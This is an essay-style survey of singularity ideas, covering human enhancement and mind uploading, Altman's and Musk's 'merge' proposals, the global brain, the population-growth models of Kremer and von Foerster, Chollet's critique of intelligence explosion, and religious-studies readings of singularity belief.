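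A less dramatic version of the cycle could work without anyone repeatedly editing their own brain. Another comment on the *Overview* suggests that raising average IQ by two standard deviations, or about 30 points, would give the world many more intelligent people to work on further enhancement. This might start an explosion among humans, though it would be slow if each round had to wait for children to grow up.

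Of the writers discussed here, Pearce wants to change people most deeply. He describes a comprehensive redesign of "human nature" that covers moods and motives as well as intellect. He writes that biohackers could make unpleasant experience physically impossible. He considers present human nature the greatest underlying threat to the future of sentient life, greater than a runaway AI, because evolution has left people disposed to violence.

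### Copying the brain

Whole brain emulation would keep the organization of a human mind and replace the material it runs on. Engineers would scan a brain in great detail, turn the scan into a working model and run it on a computer. Randal Koene, who argues for this route in the volume by Eden and colleagues, calls the result a "substrate-independent" mind.

Estimates of the computing power needed vary widely. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with computer vision programs and estimated that matching it would take a billion calculations per second, about the speed of an average supercomputer at the time. He extrapolated to ten trillion for the whole brain, or ten thousand supercomputers. Computers had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that pace a single supercomputer would reach his figure in about 27 years. Kurzweil's figure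 for the brain is a thousand times higher, which adds another twenty years. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. If so, the hardware of the day might have fallen short by a factor of ten billion, or about 67 years of progress at Moravec's rate. A fast enough computer would still need the scan and the model.

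An emulation would think like the person it came from, but its owners could speed up, copy and edit it like other software. Speed alone would make it only "weakly" superhuman in Vinge's sense, and a stronger mind would need changes to its design. Emulation also might not change people at all. If the scan left the original person unharmed, they would go on living with the same brain while the copy did the superhuman work. Eden and colleagues expect that working uploads might force us to radically revise our notion of personhood.

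### Merger as the outcome to prefer

Someone can hope that people will merge with machines without believing that the Singularity depends on it. Vinge asked what people would want if they could shape the Singularity to fit their most extravagant hopes. He answered "that humans themselves would become their own successors", that their knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice, and that those who stayed as they were would be treated kindly.

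He then raised a problem with his own hope. To live forever, a mind would have to keep growing, because otherwise it would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. But as it grew, it might eventually have little fellow feeling with the person it had once been. Even in the best case, becoming one's own successor might not be very different from being replaced by someone else.

Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, makes the practical case in *The Merge* (2017), where he calls a merge with machines "probably our best-case scenario". He reasons that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people should want a single team whose members all care about one another. Otherwise, humans may serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. He thinks the merge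 has already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. It could continue through electrodes in the brain, or everyone could become close friends with a chatbot.

These examples are too different for one argument to cover. A social media feed can influence a person's feelings, but the person and the feed are hardly a team whose members care about each other. Friends can still want different things, so friendship with a chatbot would not remove the conflict that worries Altman. Only a very close connection could remove it, and even that might not if the human contributed almost nothing to the joint decisions. In *We're not in the merge* (2017), the software developer Alex Hudson objected to another part of the essay. He pointed out that the traditional singularity was a claim that machines would improve too fast for anyone to predict the future.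 Altman's merge is about human intelligence accelerating, and it assumes that the machines will want to take people along.

Elon Musk gave a similar reason for founding Neuralink, which makes brain implants. At the company's 2019 presentation, he said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and a fast enough connection would let them go along with it. If Anyone Builds It answers that screens already deliver information to the brain quickly, because the human visual system takes in words well. To do better, an implant would have to connect with a person's thoughts, beliefs and skills in the right way, and scientists are still far from decoding how the brain stores them. An AI could also use the connection, perhaps ten thousand times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call the attempt to keep up "doomed". Their objection is strong if people merge with AI to compete with it, but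 weaker if they merge to share what a friendly AI achieves.

Altman has kept to the idea. In June 2025 he wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that the merge happens slowly, as TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* reports. Two months later his own brain-interface company had an $850 million valuation before it had fully launched, according to The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds*. In May 2026 he said that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people" rather than entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasts this with the 2017 essay, in which he did not expect humanity to keep its present form for long. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that the outcome he considers good would itself mean human extinction. Whether that is fair depends on whether merged beings would still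 count as human, which is also the weak point in Kurzweil's account.

### Enhancing people while AI waits

In 2000, Yudkowsky wanted to build a seed AI as soon as possible, with human enhancement as a fallback. He and Soares now want governments to stop the race to superintelligence, and they consider making humans smarter the most promising of several investments to make afterwards. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they explain that enhanced researchers might solve the alignment problem, that is, how to build an AI that reliably wants what its makers intend. They think the problem is solvable, but that today's researchers are not close to solving it and cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right.

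Yudkowsky and Soares compare these researchers to alchemists, who were sure they knew how to make gold. Knowing how to do something should feel different from wrongly believing that you know, but the alchemists could not tell the difference. In most sciences, people can survive such mistakes and learn from them. With superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the first serious mistake could kill everyone. People "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were rationalizing and stop expecting flawed ideas to work.

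Yudkowsky and Soares would rather enhance people than ask an AI to do this work, because humans come "pre-aligned", and a modestly smarter person would have much the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. If Anyone Builds It relies on people's motives staying the same while their intellect improves, which is almost the opposite of Pearce's view that those motives are the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a group of enhanced people might try to seize power. They would therefore choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and place them in a well-designed institution, which suggests that being human is not enough to make someone safe.

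They are very uncertain whether the plan as a whole would work, and they expect the enhanced researchers to need years or decades. That would make the plan useless during a race, because ordinary AI companies would finish first. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that smarter people might also design better treaties, or advance medicine so quickly that there would be less reason to hurry with AI.

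An obvious objection is that some of the smarter people would go to work on AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2025) accepts that this would raise the risk but argues that the benefits are probably greater. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would make it safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one. He also thinks that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones, just as a surgeon needs more knowledge to heal a patient than to cut one. Extra intelligence should therefore help careful people more than reckless ones. That is plausible for alignment, but it assumes that the careful people have enough time, so the argument is much stronger if AI development has been halted. Without a halt, one enhanced researcher might speed up AI next year and another might solve alignment twenty years later,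 which would be too late.

### Enhancement as a technological event

Implants, gene editing and emulation are all technologies, so for most of these writers a singularity made by enhanced people would be both a technological event and a change in human nature, and there is no need to choose between the two. Pearce suspects that the contrast between biological and artificial superintelligence is a "false dichotomy", because his biohackers would use AI at every stage and carry some of it in their bodies. Even Yudkowsky's rule of 2000, which required a Singularity to come from technology, allowed for changes to the brain.

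The writers still disagree about what the change in people does.

| Writer | How people change | Role of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pearce | Adults rewrite their own genes with the help of AI | It triggers the singularity |
| Kurzweil | Tiny robots join their brains to AI | It is part of what "Singularity" means |
| Vinge | Tools, networks and implants amplify them | It is one possible trigger, and the outcome he would prefer |
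| Altman | They join with AI through implants or close relationships | It is the outcome he prefers |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Biotechnology makes some researchers more intelligent | It prepares people to build superintelligence safely |

Few of them claim that people *must* change before a singularity can happen. That would be true only if machines could not bring one about without enhanced humans. Pearce comes closest to saying so. He doubts that digital computers will ever be conscious, and he thinks that what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence needs consciousness. But Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion does not need conscious machines, so Pearce's argument works only for his richer kind of superintelligence. In *The Case for Cyborgs*, Alice Albrecht, who founded a company that uses AI to augment human intelligence, gives a more practical reason. She expects the current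 generation of AI to stop improving fairly quickly, so that getting closer to superintelligence will require augmented people. AI systems have kept improving since she wrote, which makes the need for augmented people look less pressing.

Enhancement changes an individual's capacities, and perhaps their moods and motives. But work, law and the tools everyone uses can change people's shared way of life without any implants or new genes.

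## The case that the whole of society is what changes

Some writers expect the singularity in the network of people, firms, institutions and tools, rather than in a machine or an enhanced person. A few believe it began there long ago. On this view, human nature changes in the sense that people's shared way of life changes. Individual brains can stay much as they are, because the gains come from how people are connected.

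This claim is harder to test than the claim about machines, because nobody can identify the moment when a network becomes superhuman. But it has a long run of numerical evidence, and one version included an exact date.

### The noosphere

The best-known early version comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist whose main work, *The Phenomenon of Man*, appeared in 1955. Geologists already called the layer of living things around the Earth the biosphere. Teilhard held that a layer of thought had grown over it, which he called the *noosphere*, from the Greek word for mind.

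Teilhard explained its growth by a supposed law that matter becomes more conscious as its organization becomes more complex, from molecules to cells to animals with brains. Most successful species spread out and split into new ones, but humans spread over the whole planet and remained a single species whose members could exchange ideas. Because the Earth's surface is limited, further population growth pressed people together, and they had to organize more tightly. The radio networks and calculating machines they built also linked their minds. By Teilhard's law, this growing complexity should produce a higher consciousness of the whole species. He expected the process to converge on a final unity, which he called the Omega Point.

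One worry is that such a unity would erase its members' individuality. The novelist David Brin wrote in 1998 that he had never found the idea appealing in its standard form, where one great being absorbs everyone and thinks a single thought at a time. Teilhard denied that this would happen because he thought true union makes its parts more distinct, as the cells of a body become more specialized than cells that live alone.

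The biologist Julian Huxley wrote the introduction to the 1959 English translation of Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*. He adopted the idea of the noosphere but could not follow Teilhard in reconciling the supernatural side of Christianity with evolution. Huxley thought cultural inheritance had brought human evolution into a much faster phase, which people could partly direct. Genes pass only from parents to children, while ideas, customs and tools can pass between any two people and accumulate over generations. In his 1957 essay "Transhumanism", he wrote that the human species could transcend itself as a whole, not only through exceptional individuals. He pictured people remaining human while realizing new possibilities of their nature. Transhumanism now suggests implants and gene editing, but Huxley used the word to express a hope for all of society. He also supported eugenics and did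 not rely on better institutions alone.

Huxley's mechanism is much stronger than Teilhard's. Anyone can observe that knowledge accumulates, but there is no agreed way to measure the complexity or consciousness in Teilhard's law. Few people think a national tax system is conscious, even though it is extremely complex.

### The global brain

Later writers put less weight on consciousness and more on solving problems. One of the four routes Vinge listed in 1993 was a network that "wakes up" together with its users. He suggested that designers treat a team on a local network as a "combination organism" and work out rules of order for it, so that the team could use each member's expertise without egos getting in the way. He thought the Internet was advancing faster than any other project of this kind. He compared it to the biologist Lynn Margulis's vision of the biosphere as a data processor,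 but a million times faster and with millions of people as its intelligent agents. He did not explain what would make such a network wake up.

In the 1990s, Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, and his colleague Johan Bollen proposed making links on the Web behave like connections between neurons, which tend to strengthen when the neurons are often active together. A link would grow stronger whenever someone followed it, and if many people went from page A to page B and then to page C, the system would add a direct link from A to C. As users looked for what they wanted, the links would come to reflect which ideas belong together. Heylighen and Bollen tested this on a network of 150 common English nouns that started with random links. As visitors chose the words that seemed most closely related, groups of related words formed. The experiment showed that a network can acquire a structure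 its users didn't plan. But people still did the thinking, and the resulting set of associations was more like a memory than a mind.

Heylighen later used the global brain to argue against the machine view. In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, he argued that intelligence depends on constant, rich contact with the world through perception and action. A program that improves itself inside a computer lacks this contact, while billions of people with their instruments and machines already have it. He concluded that superhuman intelligence can emerge only in a distributed form. But engineers can connect a program to the same users, sensors and laboratories, so his premise counts much less against a connected machine than against an isolated one.

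Damien Sullivan argued that the global brain had already arrived, in a mailing-list debate about Vinge's ideas excerpted in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Language, writing, money and law let people form companies that make things no single mind can grasp, and Sullivan had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. A chief executive has an ordinary human consciousness but bases decisions on a superhuman amount of earlier work by others. Sullivan also argued that people in rich countries resemble people elsewhere and are just better organized, thanks to mass literacy, reliable contracts and trust. He thought direct links between brains would transform individuals, but that groups would still work through the same kind of cooperation that companies already practise.

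Vinge took seriously a related scenario he called "Metaman", after Gregory Stock's 1993 book about humanity and its machines as one superorganism. He expected it to bring a gentle takeoff. In the same debate, he considered it as likely as intelligence amplification, and thought both less likely than either a very sudden takeoff in finely distributed computer systems or no singularity at all. He recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference who thought the Metaman version had happened centuries ago.

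If that person was right, "singularity" has become a name for modern history. Human affairs did not go on as before once there were markets, printing and joint-stock companies. Yet people lived through the change and understood much of it, which fits badly with Vinge's idea of a barrier to understanding. To count as a singularity, the growth of society would need some feature that separates it from ordinary progress, and a mathematical model of population supplies one.

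### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer set out this model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that each person has about the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology then improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. He also assumed that, for most of history, better technology made populations larger but not richer, because they grew until food per person fell back to subsistence.

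Let *p* be the population and *A* the level of technology. With a fixed amount of land, output is *A* times *p*^α, where α lies between 0 and 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is therefore *A* times *p*^(α−1). The population settles where this equals the subsistence level, so *p* grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as *A*, in percentage terms. If *A* grows at the rate *gp*, the population grows at the rate *gp*/(1−α). Writing *k* for *g*/(1−α) gives

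dp/dt = k p²

Dividing both sides by *p*² shows that 1/*p* falls at the constant rate *k*. If the population starts at *p*₀, then after *t* years

1/p = 1/p₀ − kt, so p = p₀ / (1 − k p₀ t)

The bottom of the fraction reaches zero when *t* = 1/(*k p*₀). At that date, which is finite, the population becomes infinite.

Ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time, because it doubles at fixed intervals. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) gives the example of bacteria, which double every few hours in ideal conditions but cannot think of ways to do better. In Kremer's equation, each doubling takes half the remaining time. Suppose a population of one billion is 200 years from the date when the equation gives an infinite population. It reaches two billion after 100 years, four billion after another 50 and eight billion after another 25. The intervals keep halving and add up to 200 years.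 This is a singularity in the original mathematical sense, and it does not require any mind above the human level.

Kremer found that for most of history the population growth rate rose roughly in line with population itself. That pattern could have other causes, so he also used a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by 1500, before Europeans reconnected them. Their technology did roughly follow their size, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. But the comparison rests on only five cases, and the Old World also had more plants and animals suited to farming.

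### Friday 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) had reached nearly the same equation three decades earlier in *Doomsday*. Biologists often assume that growth per head slows as a population becomes crowded, so the population follows an S-shaped curve and levels off. Von Foerster and his colleagues at the University of Illinois doubted that this holds for creatures that can communicate. People can form coalitions until the whole population acts as one player in a two-person game against nature. More people may then make the coalition more effective and so raise growth per head.

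They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

Here *N* is the population and τ is the number of years until "doomsday", which the fit placed at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. Kremer's equation requires an exponent of exactly 1. The typical error was about 7%. The team calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence available to him, and Napoleon to within 30. The formula works less well in the distant past, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

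The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population by the formula | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | About 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.88 billion | About 6.2 billion |
| 2024 | 63 billion | 8.2 billion |

World population was above the formula's prediction in 1960 but about a tenth below it by 2000. Actual growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, while the formula required only about 1.6%, so population moved ahead of the prediction. The growth rate required by the formula then rose to 3.7% by 2000, while the actual rate fell. IBTimes UK says population began to lag around 1993, but *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Willms, says it was still ahead in 1994. The disagreement is small, because the formula gives about 5.6 billion for 1994 and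 the actual population was close to that.

Population growth slowed because people had fewer children as contraception spread, women gained education and jobs, and families moved to cities. New ideas now raised incomes instead of population, so the second half of Kremer's loop no longer held. Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of his model, in which population growth falls once incomes are high enough. The UN expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

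UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* reported that the date passed without the event. Researchers marked the date with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, where participants also discussed superintelligent computers, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong*.

Von Foerster may not have expected population to follow his equation. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the 1960 article as tongue-in-cheek and points to its discussion of how society could regulate its own numbers. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, which would have had to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The global birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half, mostly because of families' private decisions. Population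 is still growing, partly because people live longer.

This failure supports part of the case for society. The feedback loop that was heading for infinity ran through the whole population, and changes in people's shared way of life and in what they wanted stopped it, rather than anything done in a laboratory. If a singularity can happen through society as a whole, society can apparently also stop one.

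### More's surge

Population models treat an idea as useful to everyone as soon as someone has it. Max More thought this assumption was the mistake in talk of a sudden singularity. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He doubted that there would be a quick jump to superintelligence, and argued in 1998 that even a sudden jump would have gradual effects.

More argued that even a superintelligence would need a great deal of money to change the world, along with the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of them slower than itself. It could design a factory in an afternoon, but someone would still have to buy the land, get the permits and pour the concrete. Physical changes would take time unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology already existed. He thought a lone superintelligence, or even a few, would do little to speed up overall growth, and that their effect would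 be small compared with that of billions of augmented people and the corporations that organize them. He gave the example of office computers, which businesses had used for decades before clear gains in productivity appeared, because they first had to reorganize their work around them.

Hal Finney, a participant in the mailing-list debate, reached a more worrying conclusion from similar premises. He thought ideas might leave laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, producing a "social shear" between people who pushed ahead, people who hung back and people who tried to hold society together. In the posts collected by Finney and colleagues, the economist Robin Hanson replied that growth had long worked this way, with always more ideas than anyone could put into practice.

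More's argument is convincing for a few superintelligences that depend on existing firms. He said the outcome depended on how many there were and how far they outperformed people. Software is easy to copy, so a few may soon become many. A company built around such machines from the start would also have fewer old habits to change. The computer example shows that delays of decades can happen, but the next delay need not be as long.

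A broad change need not be slow. In Overcoming Bias' *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson counted four earlier jumps in the rate of growth: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained a lot relative to outsiders. Hanson concluded that the change had happened to a whole region, and that those who start such transitions gain less of an advantage each time, because knowledge spreads more easily and economies depend more on one another. Yet he expected the next transition to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. He and More agreed that one machine would not leave everyone else behind, but they disagreed completely about the pace. A commenter on Hanson's post noted that competitors could easily copy a plough or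 a steam engine, whereas an AI's owner can keep its code on a private server.

### Chollet's argument from civilization

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued against the idea of a single self-improving mind. He held that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, and that a person with an excellent brain who grew up alone in the wilderness would invent very little. No individual human has designed a mind greater than their own, and Chollet saw no reason to expect an individual AI to do so. He thought civilization could create such a mind through the work of many people over many generations, and he concluded that civilization as a whole improves itself.

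Chollet then pointed out that this process has been running for a long time without exploding. Science is his main example. Scientists produce tools that help them do more science, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Yet he judged that progress has been roughly steady, and that physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous fifty years. Later discoveries are harder, and larger research communities spend more effort coordinating and keeping up with each other's work. A superhuman AI would join this system as one more contributor and run into the same obstacles.

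Chollet poses a serious challenge to Good because he accepts that improvement leads to further improvement but denies that an explosion follows. The weakest part of his argument is the step from people to AI. Yudkowsky replied that year that the brain must matter a great deal, since chimpanzees who grow up among humans learn none of their science. Civilization multiplies what a brain can do, so the benefit depends on the brain. A mind as far above people as people are above chimpanzees might likewise get far more out of the same libraries. Chollet's evidence from science also concerns researchers whose minds stayed the same. It shows diminishing gains from adding more people of the usual kind, but it is weaker evidence about adding better minds or much cheaper ones.

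### Machines as the missing researchers

The population model suggests another reply. The loop broke because new ideas stopped producing more people, and therefore enough new researchers. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes this slowdown as the cancellation of the singularity that von Foerster's curve had predicted. Industrial machinery made up for part of the loss by letting each person produce more, but research still depended on people. AI might repair the loop by turning money into researchers without requiring more people.

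The repaired loop would work as follows:

1. Researchers, human or artificial, have ideas that raise output.
2. Firms spend part of the extra output on computers.
3. The computers run more artificial researchers, who have more ideas.

The second step replaces the decision to have children, which is where the old loop failed. A company can also copy a trained program much faster than a child can grow up. In Kremer's growth equation, *p* can count AI systems instead of people.

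Chollet could answer that extra researchers of any kind face harder problems as they go on. If doubling their number only offset the rising difficulty, progress would stay steady however little they cost. More could add that firms and governments would still have to put the ideas to use. Both objections imply a slower loop, but neither gives people back their old position in it. As long as the artificial researchers rely on human laboratories, customers and suppliers, society as a whole is still improving itself. If machines took over those roles too, a change that began in society would become the one Good described.

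## The case that the singularity is a modern story of salvation

Machines, enhanced people or whole societies might bring about a singularity. Some scholars don't ask which, and instead study the people who expect one. They treat the singularity as a belief about how humans will be transformed, and ask where the belief came from, who holds it and what it does for them.

Vinge noticed the resemblance to religion early. In the afterword to his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, he called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that, as the year 2000 approached, religious interest in transcendental events coincided with what he considered objective evidence of a singularity. The science writer Adam Becker quotes the afterword in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his 2025 book about Silicon Valley's hopes for the future.

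### Doubts inside the movement

Others who took the idea seriously were less sure that the overlap was an accident. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and an open debate followed in September 1998. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) republished eight of the comments under the same title.

David Brin placed Vinge in a long tradition of hopes that people can rise to a higher state. Most versions relied on prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline. Brin called a newer version, which relies on knowledge and skill, "techno-transcendentalism". Its followers included Marxists, Freudians and eugenicists, then enthusiasts for nuclear power in the 1950s and for space colonies in the 1970s and 1980s. In the 1990s some people expected encryption to bring perfect freedom. Brin noticed that such hopes often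 came with contempt for existing society, which could be unkind to "bright philosophers, or nerds".

Nuclear reactors and encryption both work, but people were disappointed because they had expected these technologies to do more for them. If the singularity follows Brin's pattern, superhuman machines could arrive without bringing the salvation people expect.

Brin nevertheless considered a singularity highly likely, because he found the alternative "simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading, so everyone was doomed unless wisdom grew quickly. That is a reason to hope for a singularity, but not to expect one, and Brin's own history of techno-transcendentalism should have made him suspicious of this reasoning.

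The Australian writer Damien Broderick passed on a classification by Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, who had distinguished three things that people meant by the word:

- **The Transcension:** people change, through augmentation or uploading, into something completely different and unknowable.
- **The Inflexion Point:** progress follows an S-shaped curve, and this is the point where it stops speeding up and begins to slow down.
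- **The Wall, or Prediction Horizon:** after this date, events become too strange for people to predict or understand.

Sandberg called the Transcension "the most dangerous of the three versions" because it is the most overwhelming. People end discussions by saying that nobody can predict anything beyond it, much as some believers invoke the will of God. They may also come to see it as destiny and feel helpless. His warning is about how people think and act, and it leaves open whether a Transcension will happen. Hanson agreed and asked Vinge to rebuke his more devout followers. Vinge kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but replied that if the change came slowly, speculating about them would be a matter of life and death.

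Yudkowsky's comment was the most religious in tone. He called the final stage the "Techno-Rapture" and declared that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity. He also thought the Singularity was good and unavoidable. Vinge felt a strong emotional pull towards this view and took that as a reason for caution. He pointed out that many successful ideologies had paired "this is good" with "this is inevitable", whether or not their claims were true. Two years later, Yudkowsky's principle of Ultratechnology was partly an attempt to keep such talk out of the subject.

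### Apocalyptic texts and popular robotics

Religious studies scholars have examined the resemblance more systematically. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world and found three shared elements: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, give a fuller version of this comparison. They name Moravec and Kurzweil as the main modern authors and the Book of Revelation as one of the ancient sources.

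| Apocalyptic religion | Moravec, Kurzweil and similar authors |
|---|---|
| Believers feel alienated from the world | Brains learn slowly and bodies die |
| A heavenly new world replaces this one | Thinking machines spread through the universe in what Moravec calls a "Mind Fire" |
| People receive purified bodies | People upload their minds into machines |
| Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before its final destruction | Technology creates a paradise on Earth before biological life loses its place |

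The singularity story closely resembles the story of salvation, which helps explain its popularity. Many Western readers already know this plot, so they can follow it without knowing anything about computers.

However, Geraci chose authors who hope to leave their bodies behind. Good and Chalmers argue from the ability of machines to design better machines, and their arguments don't depend on a heaven or new bodies. Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, which makes the machine a kind of saviour, but he didn't promise an afterlife. The comparison therefore fits merger and uploading much better than the intelligence explosion.

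It is also unclear why the two sets of beliefs are alike. Geraci's follow-up article, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), traces the modern beliefs to the influence of Judaism and Christianity on Western culture. The link is obvious in some cases, such as that of the physicist Frank Tipler, who first presented his ideas as pure science and later made clear that he was a devout Catholic. Tipler expects a future God to resurrect everyone and calls that God the Omega Point, which was Teilhard's name for his final unity. But most people fear death, and they might hope for a machine that defeats it even if they had never heard of Revelation.

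A comparison between cultures is better evidence. CenSAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypse*, published by a British centre for the study of apocalyptic movements, reports a "functional absence" of similar ideas in India in the late twentieth and early twenty-first centuries. This supports Geraci's explanation, although India also had far fewer computers per person than the United States. It also reports that Indian supporters are few but increasing as science fiction and the Internet spread. People without a Christian background can apparently take up the story once they encounter it.

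Scholars of religion also disagree about how deep the resemblance goes. Geraci and Robinson report that the theologian Noreen Herzfeld found advocates of a posthuman future to be at odds with most Christian promises of transcendence. In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, Tirosh-Samuelson calls transhumanism a secular faith. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI, argues that anxiety lies behind both the hope that AI will save people and the despair that it will destroy them. Her account therefore includes people who expect AI to kill everyone, whom a theory about the wish for heaven would leave out.

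### The hope of not dying

Kurzweil's plans for his father show why scholars compare the singularity with resurrection. His father, a conductor, died of a heart attack in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil keeps fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and other papers. He expects an AI to recreate his father from these papers, DNA from the grave, and memories that tiny robots would collect from the brains of people who knew him. Kurzweil claims the recreation would be more like his father than his father would be if he had lived. Nobody yet knows how to extract memories from a living brain.

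The philosopher Diane Proudfoot analysed such hopes in the volume by Eden and colleagues. She compared claims about "software immortals" with religious doctrines of the soul and resurrection, and then tested their logic. Defenders of uploading usually say that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever the pattern continues. The trouble starts if engineers make two uploads from one scan of a woman's brain:

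1. If she is identical to the first upload, she is also identical to the second, because both have her pattern.
2. Two things that are identical to the same person must be identical to each other.
3. The uploads are two separate minds, which may go on to have different experiences, so they are not identical to each other.
4. She therefore cannot be identical to both, and nothing about the uploads favours one over the other.

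Making only one upload does not solve the problem. Proudfoot argues that if an upload would be a mere copy when a second one existed, it is also a mere copy when it is the only one.

Defenders can reply, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, that strict identity matters less than people think and that a continuing copy is about as good as ordinary survival. But they would then be conceding that the original person may die. In a published comment on the chapter, Heylighen agreed with Proudfoot about the religious parallels but dismissed much of her logic as "analytic nitpicking", on the grounds that scientists can do little with such distinctions. He may be right for engineers, since the upload would run the same way whoever it was. For someone who wants to avoid dying, though, the most important question is whether the upload would be them.

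Proudfoot uses terror management theory to explain why people believe in software immortality. According to this psychological theory, people hold on to certain beliefs because these help them cope with knowing they will die. Heylighen doubted that this explanation was needed. He thought belief in an afterlife is so widespread that even convinced atheists absorb it and may try to give it a scientific form.

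For *On Not Dying* (2020), the anthropologist Abou Farman did fieldwork among immortalists, who hope that technology will let them live indefinitely, including cryonicists, who arrange to have their bodies frozen after death. Farman traced their projects to tensions in secular thought. Secular people deny that there is a soul, an afterlife or a cosmic purpose, yet many still want their lives to continue and to mean something. Immortalists look for both in science by treating the self as information that can outlast the body and take part in the development of the universe.

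Farman, unlike Geraci, explains the belief as a product of secular culture rather than a leftover from Christianity. Farman's account also shows that a community can offer its members practical projects to share as well as a hope. But people who arrange to be frozen are an unusual group. Many AI researchers may expect an intelligence explosion without wanting to live forever, and we can learn little about them from fieldwork among immortalists.

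### Why experts go along with the story

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann (2008) suggests that the story became respectable because experts trust one another. Large research projects bring together specialists who cannot check one another's work. A physiologist has to trust an electronics engineer, for instance, and both want to believe that their combined efforts will produce something wonderful. They would object to an extravagant claim in their own field but let one pass in somebody else's. Nordmann argues that people in this setting have little incentive to challenge the "singularitarian myth".

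This is plausible, but Nordmann's essay contains no interviews or survey data to support it. His evidence against accelerating progress is also thin. He compares his life since 1956 with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and saw electric light, cars, antibiotics and nuclear power arrive. Child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80% during her lifetime, and he saw nothing comparable in his. A reader replied with a long list of later changes, from heart pacemakers to the Internet. The same reader objected more convincingly that past acceleration is only supporting evidence for a singularity, which depends on whether anyone can build an AI that improves itself.

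Nordmann is more convincing about extrapolation. In 2002 people could send a computer two bits per minute through a brain-machine interface, and by 2006 they could send forty. Enthusiasts extended the trend and concluded that such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. They ignored how hard users had to concentrate to send each bit. This criticism weakens Kurzweil's extrapolations but does little to weaken Good's argument, which doesn't depend on extending a trend.

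In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres looked for the story's origins in politics. They traced seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism and effective altruism, through their texts and leading figures, and concluded that much of the motivation for building human-level AI goes back to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argued that discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build such AI, and that promises of utopia help AI companies avoid accountability. In the symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduced, Syed Mustafa Ali criticized Geraci for overlooking race and colonialism.

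Julian Huxley promoted both transhumanism and eugenics, so the historical link is real in his case. But an idea's origins are weak evidence about the views of people who hold it today. An engineer might build AI out of curiosity or for a salary without knowing who Huxley was. To show that discriminatory attitudes persist, critics need evidence about current researchers and their systems as well as this history.

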